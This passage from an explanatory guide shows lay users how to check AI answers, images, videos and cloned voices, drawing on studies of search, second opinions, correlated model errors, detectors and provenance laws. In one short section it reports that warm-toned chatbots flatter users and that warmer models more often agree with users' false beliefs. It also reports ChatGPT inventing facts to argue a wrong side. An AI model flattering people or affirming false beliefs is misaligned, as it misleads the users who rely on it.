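The agent was worst at checking whether a citation pointed to the right page of a decision, finding only 52.8% of those errors. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to free databases, which often leave out the official page numbers. A person checking the citation by hand without a subscription would have the same problem.

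## Comparing the answer with a web search or a second AI

An answer's citations lead only to pages the AI chose, and those pages may contain the same mistake. To check the answer against other sources, a user can search the web, which usually takes a few minutes and some judgment about which pages to believe, or ask another AI, which takes perhaps half a minute. Either way, agreement is weak evidence if the second source was likely to make the same mistake as the first.

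### Choosing the words to search for

A search works best when it includes the question but not the AI's answer. To check the AI Overview that dated Bob Marley's museum to 1987, "Bob Marley Museum opening date" is a better search than "Bob Marley Museum opened 1987", which favors pages that mention 1987.

The wording of a search made a large difference to its results in a study of false news by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. When people pasted a false article's headline or web address into Google, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, and searches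 for "famine" without it never did. Reliable outlets hadn't used the phrase, so searching for it returned sites that had.

A user who searches the web for a striking sentence from a chatbot's answer may find the page the chatbot took it from and mistake that page for independent confirmation.

### Searches that made false news more believable

Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. They encouraged or required some participants to search online first, and used professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the standard. The table shows by how many percentage points searching raised the share of ratings that called an article true.

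| Study | When people searched | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before rating articles less than 48 hours old | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Between two ratings of an article less than 48 hours old | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | Between two ratings, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Between two ratings of a new article about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Before rating new articles, with a Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

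Searching made people more likely to believe both true and false articles. In the three studies where people rated an article before and after searching, belief rose more for false articles than for true ones, and the rises of 2.1 and 3.0 points for true articles could be due to chance. In the second study, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article false changed their rating to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated a false article true changed theirs to false.

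Aslett and colleagues explain this with "data voids", subjects on which search engines find little reliable coverage. Low-quality sites often reuse one another's stories, so a reader who looks up one of these stories finds several sites that seem to confirm it. In the fifth study, a browser plug-in recorded what Google returned. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people's search terms affected which results they saw.

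*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They seem to have doubted the videos before they searched, so they may have been looking for reasons to reject them.

Neither study tested AI answers. Searching should usually work better for everyday facts, because a network of sites is less likely to repeat a wrong opening date for a museum than a sensational news story. The risk of finding sites that repeat a false claim is greater when the AI's answer concerns breaking news, a conspiracy theory or a product that many sites are trying to sell.

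### Copies, disagreements and when to stop

Two pages count as two sources only if they got their information separately. Three travel blogs that all took a date from Wikipedia, for example, count as one source for that date. Matching sentences, the same unusual figure or the same credit line suggest that one page copied the other or that both copied a third. A user who suspects this can search for a distinctive sentence in quotation marks to see where else it appears. The earliest page is often the original.

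A user can stop searching after finding a source with first-hand knowledge, such as the embassy that issues a visa. Without one, it is reasonable to look for two pages that don't draw on the same source, if the fact is an ordinary one. If a few minutes of searching turn up neither, the claim is unconfirmed but not necessarily false.

When sources disagree, a user can first check whether they answer the same question. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne asked which country has the world's largest forested area per capita. French Guiana has the highest figure, but it is a French territory, not a country. The correct answer during the experiment was Suriname, and Guyana overtook it soon afterwards. Pages giving three different answers could therefore all contain accurate figures.

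If the disagreement is real, counting the pages on each side is a poor way to settle it. Another of their questions was which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study. A 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several sources now call the elephants first, but the dates of the two studies show that the dolphins were earlier. For the Marley museum, the best evidence is a newspaper report from the day after it opened.

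### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers often check a page by leaving it to see what independent sources say, a method called lateral reading. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a college course that teaches it. Students learn to find out whether someone has already checked a claim, trace it to its original source, and look into the people or organizations making it.

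Studies in schools suggest that this skill can be taught. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* cites several studies in ordinary classrooms where lessons modeled on fact-checkers' methods made students better at evaluating online information. It also notes that Swedish students can find such checking hard, especially those who think they are good at it. But most adults will never take such a course. The review *Citizens Versus the Internet* says that formal education is slow and unlikely to reach older people, and recommends simple rules that could become as automatic as looking both ways before crossing a road.

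These lessons mostly concern websites and posts, which have an owner or author to look up. A chatbot's answer doesn't have an author in that sense, so the reader has to find and investigate the claim's source instead. The experiments on false news also suggest that lessons should teach students how to word a search, not just tell them to search. In the fifth study, people with lower digital literacy were more likely to search for a false article's exact headline or address.

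### Asking a second AI

The user should ask the second AI the original question without mentioning the first answer. Asking "Was it 1987?" invites agreement, as experiments on doubting a chatbot's answer have found. It also helps to ask both AIs for links, because if they rely on the same page, the user still has only one source.

The second AI should come from a different developer. Asking the same one again isn't much of a check, because it may repeat its mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed tests in which students asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graduate-level science questions, 50 times each. On 77% of the question sets, at least 80% of its replies agreed on one answer, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard, but any model can repeat a mistake when it has learned something incorrectly.

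Asking a different model is more useful than asking the same one again. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 answers that one model had written to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. Taking the model's most frequent answer gave 11 correct solutions, and having a model score the candidates gave 9. Choosing the answer that separately trained models reached on their own gave 17, the most that any method could have achieved with those candidates.

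### An experiment with both options

*The Decision to Verify* observed people who could use either method. Each of its 199 participants answered six four-option multiple-choice questions. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 displayed its answer next to each question, and the researchers made three of its six answers wrong, varying at random which ones. Participants could message the chatbot, click a button for ordinary Google results, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

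The study's main statistical model implies that a typical participant, who could search the whole web, got about 70% of the questions right when the chatbot was right and about 23% when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%. These are estimates for an average question and a chatbot with a neutral tone, not observed averages. Separate models for the two conditions imply a wider gap, about 75% and 15%.

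Part of the reason is that many participants didn't check, and they were no more likely to open other pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Eighty-two people looked something up on ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. About 59% never consulted another AI, and 13% neither opened a page nor sent the chatbot a message. Participants with more trust in chatbots checked less. Hardly anyone used the links in the chatbot's answers, which accounted for 1% of the ordinary pages people opened.

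When asked how they decided whether to check an answer, 115 participants said they checked only under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. But according to the records, whether someone checked depended far more on the person than on the question. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong.

#### The effect of a warm tone

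Participants saw either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which gave the same answers but added emojis, emotional wording and the opening "Amazing question!" The warm style didn't change how often participants checked, but when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that they accepted its answer were about twice as high with the warm version.

Yazan and colleagues emphasize this effect on wrong answers because the effect on right ones fell just short of statistical significance. But the two estimates were almost the same size, so warmth may make people more likely to accept any answer. Warmth had no reliable effect on overall accuracy.

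Outside this experiment, a warm tone may come with worse answers. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), models trained to be warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

#### Other AIs and ordinary web pages

Participants who opened more pages from other AI systems, including chatbots and Google's AI summaries, gave more correct answers. The number of ordinary web pages they opened made no difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI could therefore be an alternative to web search.

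Two details weaken that suggestion. First, the association held when the first chatbot was right but was too weak to distinguish from chance when the chatbot was wrong, so there is little sign that consulting other AIs helped people catch wrong answers. Second, participants who generally used other AIs more did better than those who used them less, but a given participant did no better on the questions where they used other AIs more. If the second AI had been improving the answers, the gains should have appeared on those questions.

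Participants also chose their own sources. Those who consulted another AI may have been more careful or better at searching, which would raise their scores regardless of the other AI's answer. The statistical model controlled for trust in chatbots and familiarity with AI terms, but it couldn't control for every such difference. To find out whether consulting a second AI helps, an experiment would have to assign people to do so at random.

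The result for ordinary web pages may be too pessimistic. For each question, the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in search results, so someone who searched was likely to find pages that seemed to confirm it. The question with the lowest scores asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right, and even the correct answer was debatable. It depended on whether a law that Estonia passed in 2000 counted, or only France's recognition in 2009. Most everyday questions have clearer answers, and fewer pages repeat the wrong one.

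### AI and web search as fact-checking aids

Other experiments assigned each person one kind of help, which makes the comparison fairer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 people judge whether difficult claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. ChatGPT based its explanations on the same Wikipedia passages that other participants read for themselves, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often people judged correctly when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong.

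| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both the passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation, taking 1.0 minute per claim, and 73% of the time with the passages, taking 2.5 minutes. But people with the explanation followed most of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, and did worse on those claims than people who had no help. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't reliably fix this, although people spent 2.7 minutes per claim and evidently read them.

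Some participants did catch the mistakes, most often because the explanation contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, but its explanation was that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is more reliable, especially when the stakes are high. That conclusion depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would judge more claims correctly with the explanation than with the passages whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would judge about 84% of claims correctly with the explanation and 78% with the passages, and using the explanation would take less than half as long. But people using the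 explanation would still miss about two thirds of the AI's errors, so the passages would remain the better choice when a mistake would be serious.

Newer experiments also give mixed results. *CANDY* (2025) compared how accurately people checked 140 Chinese claims using the search engine Baidu, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and GPT-4o connected to the web. It reports that GPT-4o beat Baidu in every education group, but its figures show Baidu slightly ahead in two of eight comparisons. GPT-4o helped most in the group that did worst with Baidu, where accuracy on older claims was 68.7% with Baidu and 79.3% with GPT-4o. People were most accurate with the web-connected version in all eight comparisons.

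A fact-checking AI can also cast doubt on true claims. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5 checked 40 political headlines. It recognized 90% of the false ones, but called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that these checks did not necessarily help people tell true headlines from false ones. The paper adds that readers often know too little about an AI's training and biases to judge in advance how well it checks facts.

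Hiding the AI's verdict may prevent some of the overreliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked claims on which an AI had low confidence. Those who saw only its search results and selected evidence judged 79.3% of claims correctly when its hidden verdict was right, compared with 61.5% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower their accuracy. Raters who also saw the verdict did worse when it was wrong, which cancelled the benefit.

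A user can imitate this arrangement by asking a second AI for the strongest evidence on each side, with links and exact quotations but no conclusion. That takes longer than asking for a verdict. The quotations matter because, in Si and colleagues' experiment, the arguments for and against were no more useful than the passages, and ChatGPT sometimes invented facts to support the wrong side.

### When two AIs make the same mistake

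Different AIs have learned from much of the same text, so a mistake that is common in that text may appear in all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. In one set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

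Models from the same company shared more errors, so a second opinion should come from another company's model. But a different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies.

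The problem is worse in some subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user comparing the answers couldn't have known which model to believe.

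Liu measured how often every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 competition mathematics problems, where there are many ways to go wrong. It happened on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in a broad knowledge test. Liu attributes the 14% mainly to the multiple-choice format, which forces wrong answers to coincide. Two chatbots answering in their own words can give a wider range of wrong answers, but they may both retrieve the same mistaken web page.

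Models can also agree with one another more closely than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why students were struggling in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human raters' consensus.

#### What agreement is worth

Suppose the first AI is wrong 10% of the time, and the second confirms 90% of its right answers. Let *q* be the share of the first AI's errors that the second repeats. Of 100 answers, the second AI then confirms 81 right ones and 10*q* wrong ones, so the chance that an answer is wrong after the two agree is

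10*q* / (10*q* + 81).

| Share of errors repeated (*q*) | Chance of error after agreement | Chance the first AI was wrong after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

If the second AI repeats only 5% of the first AI's errors, agreement between them reduces the chance of a mistake from 10% to 0.6%. If it repeats half, agreement reduces the chance only to 5.8%. If it repeats 90%, it confirms wrong answers as often as right ones, so the chance stays at 10% whether or not the two agree.

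The measurements of shared errors don't give *q* directly, because they count only questions that both models got wrong. The second AI may correctly answer some of the questions the first got wrong. If it gets half of them wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the first AI's errors. Users can't measure this share for their own question, but it is probably higher where a mistake is widespread, such as a popular misconception or an outdated rule.

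Disagreement is useful at any of the lower rates because the disputed answers are much more likely than average to be wrong, but it doesn't show which AI is right. With *q* at 50%, the two AIs would disagree on 14 of 100 answers, and the first would be wrong on 5 of those and right on 9. Asking the second AI about all 100 would take 50 minutes at half a minute each, and searching the web for the 14 disputed answers would take another 28 minutes at two minutes each. Searching for all 100 would take more than three hours. The shorter method would miss five wrong answers that both AIs gave, so a claim with serious consequences still needs a search even when they agree.

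## Checking images, video and voices

The checks described so far work on sentences, which a user can search for or compare with a source. A picture, a clip or a voice message has no wording to look up. An AI system may have made or altered it, or it may be a genuine recording with a false caption. These two problems need different checks, because software that recognizes AI images can't detect a false caption on a real photograph of a flood, and a newly generated picture has no older copies to find.

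### How well people do by looking and listening

Judging a picture by eye takes little time or effort, but it can be unreliable. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people sort pictures into real photographs and images generated by Midjourney. They took 7.3 seconds per picture and got 54% right, barely better than guessing. Pavão had chosen difficult cases, but people improved little with repeated attempts.

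Studies that pool many experiments find much the same. *As good as chance* combines 56 papers with 86,155 participants and concludes that people detect deepfakes, meaning realistic media that AI has made or altered, no better than chance. Average accuracy for audio was 62%, but results varied so widely that the margin of error runs from 38% to 83%. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pools 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants, and puts accuracy at 56.1%, reliably above chance. In practice the two conclusions hardly differ, since 56% accuracy means only about six more correct answers per hundred pictures than guessing would give.

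Voices seem to be harder to classify than faces. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, the same 172 people classified 65.5% of faces correctly but only 54.0% of voices.

An overall average also hides the difference between how well people recognize fakes and how well they recognize real recordings. *DF26* (2026), a new collection of deepfake videos, includes a test in which people watched 30 clips from it and two earlier collections, and could replay each clip up to ten times. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI clips. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested 195 people on videos, and *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested people on images of everyday scenes and, in a separate group, on more unusual ones.

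| Test | Fakes recognized | Real items recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | 58% | 80% |
| Unusual images, same study | 40% | 79% |
| Clips generated from a text description, Sarfraz and colleagues | 43% | 64% |
| Videos, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 72% | 79% |
| New fake videos, *DF26* | 53% | 76% |
| Earlier fake videos (two collections), same study | 70% and 75% | 73% and 76% |

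People recognized real items at a fairly steady rate, but their success with fakes depended heavily on the method used to make them. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, participants spotted 79% of clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from a text description. A person who catches an obvious fake therefore learns little about their chances of catching a better one.

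Suppose 10 of 100 videos a user sees are fake, and the user does as well as the people who watched the new videos in *DF26*. The user would catch about 5 of the 10 fakes but also suspect about 22 of the 90 real videos, so four in five suspicions would be mistaken. A video the user judged real would still have a 6.5% chance of being fake, compared with 10% before the user judged it.

People rarely notice that they are doing badly. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were less accurate on fakes than on real videos but equally confident about both. The image test in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* suggests the same. Of the people who saw unusual scenes, 89% said they leaned toward "AI-generated" when they couldn't decide, yet this group mistook 60% of the AI images for real photographs. If they did lean that way, most of the images they mistook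 for real had raised little doubt.

#### Looking for visible faults

Normal teeth are not a good reason to accept a picture of a face as real. Popular advice is to look for odd teeth, hands or ears, but newer generators may no longer produce faulty teeth. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 100 faces from each of five generators for visible faults. They found misshapen or surplus teeth in more than a fifth of the faces from two older generators, and in none of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. Overly smooth hair was a more useful sign for GPT-5, appearing in between a fifth and a half of its faces.

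Training people to spot the right faults helps. Guo and colleagues tested 524 people and found that lessons improved accuracy for most of the generators. The improvement was usually larger when the lesson covered the generator being tested, but a lay user seldom knows which generator to study for. Newer generators weren't always harder to spot. When 342 of the participants took another test five months later, their accuracy had not dropped significantly.

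The benefit is also modest for the time it takes. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, a 30-minute lesson raised the accuracy of 32 American intelligence analysts by 9 percentage points. With that gain, someone who judges one doubtful picture a month would get about one more right in a year. Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer real photographs rather than from catching more fakes.

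### Searching for earlier copies of a picture

A reverse image search looks for copies of a picture elsewhere on the web. Google Lens and TinEye both do this for free, and it takes about half a minute. The software turns the picture into numbers that describe its shapes, colors and textures, then looks for close matches among the pictures it has already collected. It can usually find a shrunken or lightly cropped copy, but it may miss one that is mirrored, heavily cropped or covered with text.

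Suppose a post shows a man carrying a bicycle through a flooded underground station, and the caption says it happened in the reader's own city this morning. The reader saves the picture, crops out any added text and uploads it to a reverse image search. One result is a four-year-old news article that has the same picture and names a station in another country. The picture was published long before this morning, so the caption is false. To conclude this, the reader only has to trust the article's date, not its account of where the flood happened.

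That date is worth a quick check, since websites sometimes put new pictures on old pages. A second early copy, or a saved version in the Wayback Machine, confirms it. TinEye can sort its results by age, but it uses the date it found each copy, and the picture may have been online for longer.

Now suppose someone has used AI to generate a picture of the same station on fire. The search returns a few posts from the past hour and some photographs of other stations that look similar, but no earlier copy, because there isn't one. A genuine photograph that a passenger took ten minutes ago would give the same result, so the lack of an earlier copy doesn't show whether the picture is real. Trying a second search engine takes another half minute and sometimes helps, because each has its own collection. Neither will have pictures that have circulated only in private chats.

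If the search finds nothing, it is better to check the event than the picture, by using lateral reading again, this time on the caption. For a real fire, the transport operator would announce a closure, local news outlets would report it, and other passengers would post photographs from other parts of the platform.

A reverse search can also expose an altered photograph if the original is online. The reader needs no special skill to compare the two and see what has changed, such as the slogan on a protester's sign.

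#### Searching a video by its frames

Most reverse image searches don't accept whole videos, but a user can pause a clip and search with a screenshot. Searching for four frames on one search engine takes about two minutes. Sharp frames that contain something distinctive, such as a shop sign, a bridge or an unusual building, work better than blurred frames or close-ups of faces. Taking one frame from each shot helps, since people often splice old footage into new.

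Finding a match for one shot in an older video doesn't show that the rest of the clip is old. It also doesn't verify the sound, because someone may have put a new voice over genuine pictures. If the search leads to a longer original, the user can play the same moment there and listen for different words.

### Signed records and invisible watermarks

The methods described so far look for unintended traces in a picture. Some cameras and AI systems also record a file's origin, or provenance, when they create it. There are two main kinds of provenance record.

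The first is a signed record attached to the file. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and users see it as Content Credentials. The record can list the camera or AI system that made the file, the date, and later edits. The company or device that creates the record signs it with a secret digital key. The record also contains a fingerprint of the file, which no longer matches if anyone changes the file without updating the record.

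The second kind is an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID. The generator makes tiny changes across the picture or sound that people don't notice but matching software can recognize. Because these changes are part of the picture, a screenshot can preserve them.

| | Content Credentials | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| How a user reads it | Click the "CR" symbol where a site displays one, or upload the file to a free checking site | Upload the picture to Google's Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it |
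| What a positive result proves | Who signed the record, and that the file hasn't changed since | A system that uses SynthID made or altered at least part of the picture |
| What it leaves open | Whether the scene was staged and the caption is true | What the system changed, and whether the caption is true |
| What can remove it | A screenshot, or a site that discards attached data | Heavy editing or a deliberate attack |

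Neither a signed record nor a watermark can establish whether a caption is true. A camera can produce a valid signed record for a photograph of a screen showing a fake. A genuine news picture can also test positive for a watermark just because the photographer used AI to remove a lamppost.

Missing marks are much more common than forged ones. Many generators add no mark, and older files have none. Social networks and messaging apps often shrink uploaded files, which can remove a signed record, and some sites keep the record but don't display it. A user who doubts a forwarded picture can ask the sender for the original file, which takes one message and makes finding a record more likely.

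How much a missing mark reveals depends on how often the check would have found one. Let *p* be the chance that a picture is AI-made and *d* the share of AI-made pictures on which the user's tool finds a mark. If real photographs never trigger the tool, the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose a picture has a 20% chance of being AI-made. If the tool recognizes only one company's images, that company makes 30% of the AI pictures in circulation, and half of those still have a readable mark, then the tool detects 15% of AI pictures. A negative result lowers the chance that the picture is AI-made from 20% to 17.5%, which is too small a change to act on. If the tool detected 90% of AI pictures, the same result would lower the chance to 2.4%. A missing mark could become useful evidence only if nearly all generators add marks, the marks survive sharing,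 and one tool can read them all.

### What marking laws give the recipient

Laws that took effect in 2026 are meant to bring that situation closer. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the systems' output in a form that software can read. The duty covers audio, images, video and text (Lewis Silkin, 2026). It has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since December 2 to older ones.

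The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), reports that fines under the EU AI Act for unmarked content can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and that common technical standards for marking and detection are still being prepared. Systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the material are exempt.

The EU has one rule for marks that software reads and another for visible labels, which requires people and organizations that publish deepfakes to disclose clearly that the content is artificial. According to the law firm Cobalt, the labelling rule applies to those who use AI in their professional activity. An advertiser therefore has to label a deepfake, but a teenager who makes one as a joke probably doesn't, and a fraudster will ignore the rule. IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice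 on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), from Malta's data protection regulator, describes a voluntary code that helps companies meet these mandatory duties.

California's AI Transparency Act gives recipients more practical help. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, the version that came into operation on August 2 required services with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in AI images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. On September 30 the state changed these rules through SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The new act removes the million-user threshold, so the rules now cover smaller companies too, but it no longer requires companies to offer a visible label (CalMatters, 2026).

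California's law currently requires the hidden mark to identify the company, the AI system and its version, and the time of creation. The mark must also show whether the system created the content or only altered it, which helps with the news picture and the lamppost. Cropping, resizing and color changes don't count as alterations. The company must offer a free tool where anyone can upload a file or paste a link and see any provenance data the tool finds. The law doesn't cover text, so the tool can't help with a suspicious essay or email.

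Each company's tool only has to recognize that company's output, so a recipient who doesn't know which system made a picture may have to try several. Trying five would take five minutes at a minute each, and five negative results wouldn't rule out the other generators. The law allows companies to send users to a shared tool instead, which would reduce the work to one upload if many companies chose the same one.

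Provenance data can still be lost when files are shared. From January 1, 2027, California will require large online platforms to let users inspect this data and not to knowingly strip it, as far as this is technically feasible, according to the text in ETO's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. Camera makers' duties begin in 2028, according to TechInformed. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists another new law, which prohibits deleting digital watermarks.

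Even with full compliance, a missing mark wouldn't rule out AI, because people can run freely downloadable models on their own computers and switch off the marking. The laws therefore help most with pictures that weren't made to deceive anyone, such as a joke that others later passed on as news.

### Asking a detector or a chatbot

AI detectors look for statistical traces of AI in a picture or video. A user uploads the file and receives a verdict or a percentage within a minute. Detectors work without a mark in the file, so they can be used on files from any source, but they flag some real files as AI-generated and miss some AI-generated ones.

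Studies differ on whether detectors or people are better at spotting fakes. *How Good is ChatGPT at Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* (2024) cites an experiment in which the best detectors beat people at spotting videos with fake faces and voices. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people did better than the detectors. When people called a video fake, they were right 99% of the time, although they missed 29% of the fakes. *Is this real?* found that one detection program was close to chance and tended to call real videos fake, while people judged the same material fairly well.

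Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of videos. Detectors learn from examples, and Guo and colleagues note that they often become less accurate when a file comes from an unfamiliar generator or has been compressed or edited. A lay user's file often has both problems, because it comes from an unknown generator and a messaging app has compressed it. A detector's high score on its developer's own test set is therefore weak evidence that it will judge such a file correctly.

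As with citation checkers, the value of a warning depends on how common fakes are, which the percentage on the screen doesn't take into account. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI images and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. On a news site where 5% of the photographs are AI-made, about two thirds of its warnings would be mistakes, compared with a tenth on a dating site where half of the profile pictures are AI-made.

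Users can roughly estimate a detector's false alarm rate by trying it on pictures they know to be real. Testing ten photographs from their own phone, sent through the same messaging app as the suspicious picture, takes perhaps ten minutes. If the detector flags three of them, its warning about the suspicious picture means little. If it flags none, that is only mildly reassuring, because a detector that wrongly flags one real picture in five would still clear all ten 11% of the time.

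A wrong verdict from a detector can do more harm than no verdict. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites research showing that combining people's judgments with a detector's can improve accuracy, but that misleading output can push people toward wrong decisions. People over-rely on detectors as they do on written answers, so it makes sense to form an opinion before running one.

A general chatbot asked whether a picture is real can judge only by its appearance, unless it can read a watermark or search for copies. *How Good is ChatGPT at Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* tested prompts that asked for a yes or no, a probability and a list of visible faults. The list is the most useful of these to a lay user, who can look at the picture for each reported fault, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way. A probability gives the user nothing to inspect. If the chatbot finds no faults, that is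 only weak evidence that the picture is real, because recent generators often leave none that people can see.

### Calls from a familiar voice

Someone with a short recording of a person's voice can use AI to imitate that person saying anything. In a typical fraud, the caller pretends to be a grandson who has had an accident and needs money within the hour. Listening carefully is a poor defense. People in the test described above classified only 54% of voices correctly, and they weren't under the pressure of an emergency. A live call also leaves no file to upload to a detector unless the user records it.

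The better check is to hang up and call the person on a number the user already has. For a bank, this can be the number on the back of the card. The user shouldn't press redial or use a number the caller provides. A familiar name on the screen doesn't prove who is calling, because callers can fake the number that appears. If the person doesn't answer, someone likely to be with them may know where they are.

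Calling the grandson's own phone works however good the imitation is, because the user no longer has to judge the voice. A fraudster who has copied the voice still can't answer the phone without stealing it or taking over its number. If that has happened, a question that only the grandson could answer, or a password the family agreed on beforehand, may help. None of these checks will expose a lie by the real grandson.

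Ringing back takes about two minutes and no technical skill. If the caller wants $2,000, ringing back would expose 90% of frauds, and the user's time is again valued at $20 an hour, the check is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above about one in 2,700. If the caller really is the user's grandson, he has a short wait.

The difficult part is hanging up on someone who sounds frightened. Fraudsters often insist that the victim stay on the line or tell nobody, which keeps the victim from checking the story. Following a rule made in advance, such as never sending money during an incoming call, is easier than weighing the evidence while the caller is crying. The same rule covers video calls, where the face may also be fake, and messages in which a manager asks for an urgent transfer.

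## Answers that can be tested by use, and answers that need an expert

The checks described so far compare an AI's output with something else, such as a cited page, an older copy of a picture or a call to a known number. Users can test some outputs directly by using them, for example by running a spreadsheet formula to see whether it gives the right total. But someone who acts on a diagnosis may never find out whether it was right.

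Economists describe the same difference among things people buy. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, whose quality they discover in use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers often can't judge even afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine of an experience good. Car repairs are a common example of a credence good, because a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

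AI outputs fall into the same groups.

| Group | When a lay user can judge the output | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Search | On reading it | A shorter version of the user's own letter, a translation into the user's own language |
| Experience | After a trial | A formula, a recipe, a small program |
| Credence | Often never | A diagnosis, a contract clause, an investment plan |

One output can belong to several groups. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommends applying the terms to a product's attributes instead of the whole product, which also works better for AI outputs. A reader sees at once whether a translation is clear, but can't tell whether it is faithful without knowing the original language. A cook who tries a recipe for preserved beans learns how they taste, but not whether they are safe to keep, because the toxin that causes botulism has no taste.

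Luck can also hide the quality of advice. A plan that puts all of someone's savings into one company's shares is reckless even if the shares rise 20% in the first year.

### Testing a formula or a program

Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet that calculates weekly pay for 12 employees, who earn $20 an hour for the first 40 hours and $30 for each hour after that. The owner can't read the formulas but can test them in three ways.

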